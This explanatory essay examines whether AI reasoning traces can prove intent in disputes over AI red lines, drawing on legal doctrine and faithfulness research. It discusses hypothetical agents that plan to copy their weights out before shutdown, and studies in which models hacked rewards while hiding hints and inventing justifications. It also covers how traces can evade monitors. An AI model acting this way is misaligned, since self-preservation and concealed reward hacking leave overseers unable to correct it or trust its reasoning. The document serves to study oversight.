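# Chain-of-thought reasoning as evidence of intent in AI red-line disputes

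## What is a reasoning trace, and why would it matter in a red-line dispute?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning is text that an AI language model writes for itself before it answers a question or takes an action, and the record of that text is called a reasoning trace. Developers came to value this text because models solve more hard problems when they work through them in steps. Safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour, since a model will sometimes write out a forbidden plan in plain English before its behaviour reveals it.

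Governments are discussing red lines for AI, which are agreed prohibitions on behaviours or uses considered unacceptable whatever their benefits. Once a red line is binding, someone will have to decide whether a particular system crossed it, perhaps a court, a regulator, a treaty body or an inspection panel. They may find a prohibited aim in the system's reasoning trace but a record of behaviour that looks harmless. No tribunal has yet ruled on such a conflict.

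### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network passes its instructions, the user's request, and whatever it has already written through a fixed stack of layers, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write intermediate steps before answering. They do this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader usually scores the result, such as whether code passes its tests. The model therefore learns to write whatever helps it reach good results, and it may never have been trained to describe its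 own workings accurately.

The trace can affect what happens next because it becomes input. Once the model has written that the test file would be easier to change than the program, the network computes every later token with that sentence as part of its input. A network can also compute only so much in one pass through its layers, so for a long calculation the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This matters most for agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as a command line. An agent writes some reasoning, issues a command, receives the result and writes some more, so a plan from its third step may still be in its input at the thirtieth.

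But the network also has the original request in front of it throughout, and the answer can come directly from that request rather than from the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, credit Emmons and colleagues with distinguishing chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation. The sentence about the test file could have helped to produce the act, or it could be only an account given alongside it, and the wording could be identical in both cases. Researchers call the extent to which a trace reflects the computation behind an output its faithfulness, and no one can establish it from the trace alone.

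### What the red lines are, and where the talks stand

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and they asked governments to agree on some, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. They endorse no particular line. Their examples of uses to prohibit include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing a machine off as a human being. Their examples for behaviours would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody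 can switch off at once after losing control of them (the "termination principle").

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached that agreement. Binding law exists for some uses (the EU's AI Act bans certain applications outright), but campaigners are still asking states to start negotiating a general set of red lines. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, dated 24 September, the Call's organisers and their allies urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July, will not meet again until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

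Two political declarations from the autumn come closest to addressing systems that escape control. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission were the first to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China was among these first signatories. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists its terms as tests for loss-of-control scenarios, alerts about serious incidents, and a promise by developers to build in ways of interrupting their systems. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to start discussing a common framework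 for AI risk. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the result as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Those two governments have been talking to each other instead. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though President Trump said at the time that the United States was not "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) could report no details of them. The next day, UN talks on autonomous weapons were extended for two years with no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings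 Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Chan's remark comes from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Network logs would show that the agents got in but would be much weaker evidence of why, so the injured side would very likely ask for the agents' reasoning.

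### Conduct and purpose

An adjudicator can apply some red lines knowing only what happened. One example is a rule against unauthorised self-replication. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If an agent copies its weights to a server that nobody approved, it has broken the rule, whether it was trying to escape, following a badly written instruction or freeing disk space. The trace may help investigators find the copy, but they can prove the breach without it.

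Other red lines depend on purpose. A model that gives a customer the wrong delivery date may simply be mistaken. It is deception only if the model was in some sense aiming to make the customer believe something false. Similarly, an agent that is still running an hour after the operator sent the stop command may have crashed in a way that blocks the command, may be finishing a queued job, or may have moved itself elsewhere to avoid being stopped. Only the third is deliberate evasion of shutdown, and the three can look much alike from outside for quite a while.

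People disagree about what it would take for software to have a purpose, but officials already talk as if it could. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that models that had hacked into websites "have displayed intent". He was speaking on a podcast and wasn't applying a legal test, as an adjudicator would need to.

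Drafters can avoid some of this trouble by writing red lines that don't depend on intent. The Global Call's termination principle doesn't mention purpose, so an inspector could check compliance by trying to shut the system down. Its self-replication example covers systems *capable* of replicating, which a laboratory test could establish before any agent had copied anything. Its impersonation example does mention deceiving users, but it would lose little if redrafted as a duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. Prohibitions on attempts still require evidence of purpose, because agents routinely move files and a transfer is an attempted escape only if that was its purpose.

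### Three channels of evidence

An adjudicator can look for that purpose in a system's outputs, its reasoning trace, and its activations. Outputs are everything the system does that others can observe, including answers, commands, changed files, and messages sent. Their advantage is that much of the record sits outside the model, in server logs and on other people's machines. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes as it runs. Investigators usually read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception.

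Activations take up a lot of storage and developers seldom keep them all, but anyone with the weights and the complete text of a run can recompute them by feeding the text back through the network. Li and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model that had analysed computer code for security flaws. They used probes on the activations to detect whether the reasoning contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. Classifiers given only the text did about as well. A probe run on a replayed trace may therefore detect only what the text already shows, so investigators should be slow to treat its result as independent evidence.

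### Four levels of access

"The reasoning" can also mean several documents. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, ordered by how close each is to the computation, and warn that each step away from it can lose information or add distortion.

| Level of access | What the reader gets | What can be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations and the causal pathways through them | Meaning, until someone interprets the numbers |
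| Raw trace | The full reasoning text | Whatever the network computed without writing it down |
| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version that the provider releases instead | Hedges, second thoughts and self-corrections; the summary may also be more coherent than the original |
| User-facing explanation | The account in a product or a report | Fidelity, where the writer has favoured clarity, company policy or persuasion |

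The differences between a raw trace and a processed one could decide a case. For example, a raw trace might show an agent considering copying its weights out before shutdown and, in the next line, rejecting the idea as outside its task. One summariser might report only that the agent considered copying its weights, while another might leave out the whole episode as a digression. The first summary makes the agent look worse than the raw trace does, and the second removes a passage that an inspector would want to see. Li and colleagues experimented only on activations and raw traces, so their warning about summaries rests on reasoning, and they did not measure how often real summaries go wrong like this. An adjudicator should still ask first which of the four documents has been submitted and who produced it.

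### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to put a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | accusation true) / P(evidence | accusation false)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is worthless, however alarming it sounds.

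Here is an example with invented numbers. Investigators have 200 past runs of an agent and know that it was trying to get its weights out in 100 of them. The trace contains a sentence about doing so in 40 of those 100 runs, and a similar sentence in 2 of the other 100. The likelihood ratio of the sentence is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. If the odds of an escape attempt were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, the sentence raises them to 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. If they were 1 to 10, it raises them to 2 to 1, so an attempt is more likely than not. A trace without such a sentence has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61, which lowers the odds by roughly two fifths but isn't enough to clear the agent.

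Most of the difficulty lies in the second number, the rate at which innocent agents write incriminating things. If it were 20 in 100, the ratio would be 2. Multiplying the ratio for a trace by the ratio for a probe is valid only if the trace and probe results are independent given whether the accusation is true. The DeepSeek result is a reason to doubt that they always are.

### A hypothetical dispute

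Suppose a treaty forbids AI agents from copying their own weights off authorised servers. An agent writes in its raw trace that it wants to copy its weights out before it is shut down. The server logs contain only an ordinary backup that the operators had authorised. A deception probe running on the agent's activations raises no alarm. Another party to the treaty learns of the trace and alleges a breach.

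The accuser can point to a sentence that names the prohibited act and gives a reason for it. The defence can reply that no weights left the authorised servers and that the treaty is about copying. The parties would also dispute whether the ban covers a plan or an attempt. Both sides would probably cite the probe too, but its failure to flag anything is hard to interpret. Its designers built it to detect deception, and an agent that writes down its aim where its overseers can read it may not be deceiving anyone.

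## What could intent mean for an AI system?

The agent in that dispute wrote that it wanted to copy its weights out, but the logs then showed only a backup that its operators had authorised. Whether it intended a breach depends partly on what "intended" means, and criminal lawyers have long distinguished its possible meanings. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, sets out four grades of culpability in section 2.02. Many US states have borrowed from the code. No AI treaty has adopted these grades, but they are a convenient scale because each has an exact definition.

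| Grade | What the person must have in mind | Trace text that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A "conscious object" to act in that way or cause that result | "I'll copy my weights out before they shut me down" |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the conduct is of that kind, or that the result is practically certain | "This disk image includes my weights" |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | "The image might include my weights, but I won't check" |
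| Negligence | Nothing, if the person should have been aware of such a risk | Very little about the writer, though it may matter for whoever should have read it |

Proof of a higher grade of intent counts as proof of every lower one, so a ban on *knowingly* exporting weights would also cover an agent that did it on purpose. A conditional purpose counts too. An agent might write that it will copy its weights out if anyone tries to shut it down, and that condition would be no defence. A plan to copy them only with its operators' approval would not count, because that condition removes the harm the rule exists to prevent.

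The top three grades all refer to consciousness or awareness. Read literally, they would oblige an adjudicator to settle whether a machine is conscious before looking at any evidence. (The Code also defines an act as a "bodily movement", so its drafters clearly weren't thinking of software.)

### Intent as a reason for acting

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can assess an AI system's intent without deciding whether it is conscious. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds, and they infer human defendants' intent from conduct and circumstances. One sign they look for is persistence, since someone who keeps finding new routes to the same result probably wanted it. Gervais and Nay ran an agent 50 times on a programming task, building a web service with user authentication, and obstructed the work with missing components, blocked permissions and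 corrupted settings. The agent almost never simply repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different task. This is decent evidence that an agent can pursue a goal despite obstacles. But the experimenters had assigned the goal, and a red-line case would often concern a goal that nobody admits to assigning.

Computer scientists have tried to define what it means to act for the sake of a result. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with a counterfactual test, under which an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this test. Under its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent,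 provided the other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not have set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have set it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

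The definition requires numbers for how much the agent values each outcome (its utilities). In an invented example, an agent runs on a machine whose disk holds a customer database and the agent's own weights. It can copy the whole disk to an outside server, which subtracts 2 from its utility, or do nothing. The table shows three versions of the agent that value the outcomes differently.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
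|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a safe database | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Value of having its weights outside | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Utility of copying the disk | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Utility of doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing nothing, if the database is safe anyway | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Doing nothing, if the weights are outside anyway | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Doing nothing, if both are true anyway | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three agents copy the disk, because copying scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0, and all three leave identical server logs. If the database were safe anyway, Agent A would do better by doing nothing, so it copied the disk to protect the database. It would still have copied the disk if the weights were outside anyway, so moving them out was a side effect. The reverse is true of Agent B, which copied the disk to get the weights out and protected the database as a side effect.

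The simple version of the definition doesn't work for Agent C. Neither outcome alone would make it stop, since 5 is less than 8, so it seems to intend nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in the example of a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. Their solution, which Ward and colleagues keep, is to find the smallest set of outcomes that together would remove the reason to act. For Agent C that set contains both outcomes, so it intends both. For Agent A the database alone is enough, so the set excludes the weights.

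Agent A's case shows a difference between this definition and the legal ladder. If Agent A wrote "this disk image includes my weights" and went ahead, it exported them knowingly but not on purpose. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude near-certain side effects that the agent doesn't want. Whether Agent A crossed a red line against exporting weights would therefore depend on which grade of intent the drafters had chosen.

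Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how an analyst describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will stop before killing five people only if it hits one man on a side track. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the hit if the analyst treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, but intends the death if the analyst treats them as one event. An accuser could likewise find intent in Agent A's case by treating "the disk's contents are on an outside server" as a single outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and two hostile governments almost certainly would disagree.

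### Checking a written aim against behaviour

Because nobody can look up a language model's utilities, Ward and colleagues propose a test that uses only behaviour. Investigators guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. If they reran the disk case and told each agent that the database was already safe, Agent A would stop copying, while B and C would continue.

Researchers tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, after instructing it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user's question already contained "banana", but kept hinting when the question contained "apple". In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and moved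 on to "banana" once the user had said it. The model's behaviour matched its written aim in this version, but the researchers had supplied the goal, and these were single demonstrations without a success rate.

Another demonstration was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that the model had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the instructions were, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. An investigator who tells an agent that its weights have already been exfiltrated faces the same difficulty,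 because the message might also suggest to the agent that it is being evaluated. The proof that behaviour reveals an agent's own reasons assumes that the agent chooses the best action in every altered situation, and Ward and colleagues leave open how close language models come to that.

Even so, a reasoning trace can help investigators choose which outcome to guarantee in the test. In the hypothetical dispute, they could rerun the case with the weights already outside. If the agent still ran the authorised backup, getting the weights out was not, by itself, its reason for running the backup. The agent might still have had the aim it wrote down. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by that act. Ward and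 colleagues define only the intention *with which* an agent acts, and set aside intentions for the future. If a red line is meant to cover plans that an agent has written down but not begun, its drafters will need a different definition.

### Scoring a whole system

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five dimensions:

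- purpose, meaning that the system keeps to a stable objective;
- foresight, meaning that it anticipates consequences;
- volition, meaning that it starts subtasks without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, meaning that it holds to a plan through interruptions;
- coherence, meaning that its steps and explanations fit together.

Evaluators would score each from 0 to 4, using planning problems, multi-step work with tools, and stress tests, and average the scores. An average below 1.0 puts the system at level 0, and one of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a contract-drafting assistant that averages about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should then have to approve its key clauses. They call the test a measurement proposal and have not yet validated it.

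The score would be a poor way to decide whether an agent meant to do something. With equal weights, a system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Coherence includes consistency between the reasons a system gives and the actions it takes, so an agent that wrote about escaping and then ran an ordinary backup could lose points. If it would otherwise have scored 3 throughout, a drop to 1 on coherence would lower its average to 2.6 and its level from 3 to 2. The mismatch that worried the inspector would then have made the agent look less intentional. Chiappetta and Mahari want the score to determine how much oversight a system needs, and it is better suited to that. A high score might also support an argument that an agent was capable of carrying out the plan it wrote down.

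### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts hold the people who design, maintain and deploy AI to objective standards, usually reasonable care, instead of looking for intent in the AI itself. They worry that if liability requires intent and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by having a program do the work. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would ask whether its designers had built a defective product, not whether the chatbot was malicious.

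Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why courts consider a defendant's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding of their threatening character, because a looser rule might frighten other people out of lawful speech. They point out that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution. That seems right about programs, but the argument applies less to developers, who might well abandon useful systems if they were liable for every alarming sentence in a trace.

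Gervais and Nay class this position as "metaphysical denial", which is a bit unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions where a legal rule requires intention. Both pairs also place responsibility on people and companies. The presumption would cover Agent A, whose weights foreseeably left with the rest of the disk. But it infers intent only from consequences, so it can't establish a forbidden intent when an agent writes down a forbidden aim and then does something harmless, such as making an authorised backup.

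Ayres and Balkin could still treat the written aim as information about a hazard, and ask whether a careful developer would have found it and responded. This avoids most of the dispute over what the text reveals about how the model works. It also changes the rule, because a developer can take reasonable care and still have an accident that crosses the red line. Drafters who want to keep the objective approach could choose strict liability, under which taking care is no excuse.

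### Whose intent counts

A model cannot be a defendant in these disputes. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a "person" can be a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. AI agents have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human answers for them. A model's functional intent can therefore matter only as a fact about a system for which someone else is responsible.

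Under a treaty, that somebody would usually be a state. The UN International Law Commission's *Yearbook 2001* (2007) sets out the general law. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Unless the obligation itself contains a mental element, as the ban on genocide does, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Damage is not generally required either. A state that has promised to enact a law breaks its promise by failing to enact it, even if nobody can show a loss.

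Attribution is likely to cause more trouble. International law doesn't treat a company's conduct as the state's merely because the company is based there. It does so if state organs directed, instigated or controlled the conduct, or if the company was exercising governmental authority that the state's law had given it. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct while its ticket sales do not. An AI developer selling a coding agent is in the position of the ticket office. If a defence ministry runs the agent itself, the position is different, because the ministry is an organ of the state. States answer for their organs even when those organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the ministry would probably get nowhere by pleading that its agent had disobeyed. (The Commission was writing about people and institutions,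 and no court has applied the rule to an AI agent.)

In the hypothetical dispute, what the accuser must prove depends a lot on the treaty's verb. If states must not *copy* weights off authorised servers, the accuser has to prove that copying happened and attribute it to the state. A sentence in the model's chain of thought about wanting to copy itself proves neither. If states must *prevent* AI systems on their territory from *attempting* to copy themselves, the accuser has to prove the model's purpose as part of its case, but not that the state intended anything.

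### What a flagged trace shows about its readers

Suppose that on Monday a developer's monitoring software flags the sentence about copying weights out, and an engineer reads it. The company leaves the agent running with access to outside servers, and on Thursday the weights turn up on one of them. Even if the agent has no intent in any sense and the sentence played no part in the transfer, the company had a warning on Monday. To use the trace as evidence of that warning, an adjudicator needs to know only that the text existed and that somebody responsible read it, which alerts and internal messages can establish. Common-law courts make a similar distinction when they admit a statement to show that someone had notice of a danger, but not to prove that the danger was real.

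The company's culpability depends on how seriously the engineer should have taken the sentence. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. In the earlier invented example, the same sentence left an escape attempt about 2% likely or made it more likely than not, depending on the starting odds. An engineer who knew that an attempt was more likely than not would struggle to deny knowledge. A 2% chance is too low for knowledge but might be enough for recklessness, since cutting off access to outside servers is easy and recovering every copy of stolen weights may be impossible. An engineer who sincerely dismissed the sentence as noise was neither knowing nor reckless, but may have been negligent if a reasonable engineer would have checked.

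Employees of a company often each know only part of a danger. One may have read the agent's reasoning trace while another knew that the agent could reach outside servers. Gervais and Nay describe American courts combining what several employees knew and attributing it to the company, which they call an explicit legal fiction. Courts can also treat wilful blindness like knowledge, so a developer that switched off its alerts to avoid reading them might gain little. A common defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm because it came about in a new or obscure way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers of autonomous agents should not escape liability that way. The defence looks weaker still if the agent described in writing, before the harm occurred, how it could happen.

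If the weights had never left, the engineer's knowledge would matter only under a rule that required the company to act on such a warning, for example by suspending the agent or reporting the trace. A duty to report would also affect the state. A private developer's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its government, but once a regulator has the flagged trace on file, the government can hardly claim it had no warning.

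## Does a clean trace show innocence?

Suppose instead that the engineer had found nothing to flag. The weights still turn up on an outside server, and the developer hands over the agent's complete raw trace, which contains only remarks about disk space and backup schedules. The developer's lawyers offer it as proof that the agent never had a forbidden aim. The strength of that argument depends on how often something influences a model without appearing in its trace. Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions.

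### The hint experiment

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic test, which Turpin and colleagues devised in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the answer options of the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the models' written reasoning, which instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

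Most later versions of the test follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces in those cases mention relying on the hint.

The first three steps provide evidence from outside the trace that a particular influence changed the result. Investigators of a real incident usually lack such evidence.

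Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used six types of hint. Four were fairly neutral: somebody's opinion, an answer planted as the model's own earlier reply, a visual mark beside the favoured option, and an answer in the question's metadata. The other two implied wrongdoing. One exposed the grading code, and the other was a message stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Anthropic reported that when Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

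Chen's team then tried to raise the rate. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on hard maths and coding problems and rewarded correct results, expecting a model that relied more on its trace to disclose more in it. The rate rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training didn't change it.

Their last experiment tested the behaviour closest to misconduct. They rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, which is a simple form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. When asked which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint favouring "fish",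 a model would write at length about why fish was correct.

Some of the omissions counted in the main experiment may not be real. A model that gets a question wrong can get it right on a second attempt without help. If the second attempt included a correct hint, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the hint caused the change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Chen's team corrected for random guessing, but METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that the correction assumes the model guesses among all the options, when it may already have ruled some out.

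### Do newer models disclose more?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 date from early 2025 and are now well behind current models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. In 41,832 runs, hints influenced 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. An adjudicator could therefore learn very little about a particular model from an average across models.

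How often the traces acknowledged an influence also depended on its type. Across all 12 models, they acknowledged the planted earlier answer 35.5% of the time and a user's opinion 53.9% of the time. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is typical, many omissions are not attempts to hide anything. A model may mention a bad hint because it is worth arguing with, and leave out a good one because it needs no comment.

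Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so some of the differences between studies probably come from the graders. Young also found, using a keyword search, acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning text but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A keyword search can't establish that, since a trace may repeat a hint while restating the question. But the gap is a good reason to insist on the raw trace, because an adjudicator who saw only the final answers would find most of them clean.

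### Does an omission make a trace false?

Barez and colleagues think a trace should not be treated as an explanation. In their view, a faithful explanation must have sound steps, its conclusion must depend on those steps, and the steps must disclose the causes that mattered. They find traces that fail each condition. In one example, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the error or showing where the 13 came from. They would still use traces to communicate, but would not rely on them without a causal check, such as altering a step to see whether the answer changes.

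Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that traces leave out hints but deny that this makes them unfaithful. A few paragraphs can't record everything a network computes, so some omissions may result from compression. They took traces in which a hint had influenced a model but went unmentioned, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model continue from its own trace. The probability of the hinted answer still rose. Part of the hint's effect had therefore passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

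They also sampled 128 responses to each question to see whether a model that omits a hint in one response will mention it in another. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small Google model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra tries barely raised the chance for any of the three. These figures are unreliable because only 36% of the mentions the software flagged were real.

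Zaman and Srivastava's argument helps researchers more than it helps the developer's lawyers. Even if every sentence about disk space influenced what the agent did, the lawyers need the trace to be complete, and both sides of this debate agree that traces often aren't. The resampling experiment suggests that investigators who have the weights and the original prompt could usefully rerun the agent many times and check whether the forbidden aim appears in any of the traces.

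### Reasoning that a task requires

The models in the hint experiments didn't need to write anything to use the hints, a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish computation from rationalisation by whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. If a model can reach an answer without doing so, the trace may be a justification added afterwards, and there is no reason to expect it to include the true cause. If the model can reach the answer only by writing out intermediate steps, a monitor has a chance to see them. Emmons and colleagues found that models could evade a monitor in such cases only with substantial help.

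METR tested the same idea by making the clues harder to read. It suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses when it needs one, rather than as a report on the model's reasoning. Its researchers collected hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They then wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. The researchers asked each model to decode the clues without any reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

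In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found three in which a model might have both hidden its reasoning and failed to mention the clue. METR used a looser standard than Anthropic, passing a trace if it showed the main steps of decoding the clue, even if the model attributed the numbers to a dream. The models were still unreliable by the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue. The looser standard is arguably better for a red-line investigation, since an inspector who can see an agent working out how to get past a firewall doesn't need the agent to say it is trying to escape.

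METR also gave traces to o3, an OpenAI model, without showing it the clues, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without. It still identified about 99% of the runs with a clue when the clue was so simple that using it required no writing. This is probably because solving the problem honestly did require writing, so a correct answer to a competition problem with no derivation looks suspicious even if the trace never mentions a clue. It therefore helps to check whether a clean trace contains the expected legitimate work, as well as whether it shows a forbidden aim. This check won't reveal much when the legitimate task takes hardly any reasoning, as with an authorised backup.

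METR acknowledges that its researchers had to instruct the models quite forcefully to use the clues, and that the runs with clues differed from those without in other ways that could have made detection easier. It also expects traces not to reveal simple behaviours, such as letting an applicant's membership of a protected group affect how the model reads a CV, or acting slightly differently during a test.

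### Omissions from necessary reasoning

More recent work shows that disclosure isn't guaranteed even when a model needs to write to reach its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models patient records and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing, so the trace could not be justifying an answer it already had. They then deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

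Suppose the model diagnoses correctly 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% of the time without it. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depend in part on that information. For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, the actual figures were at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never used either fact.

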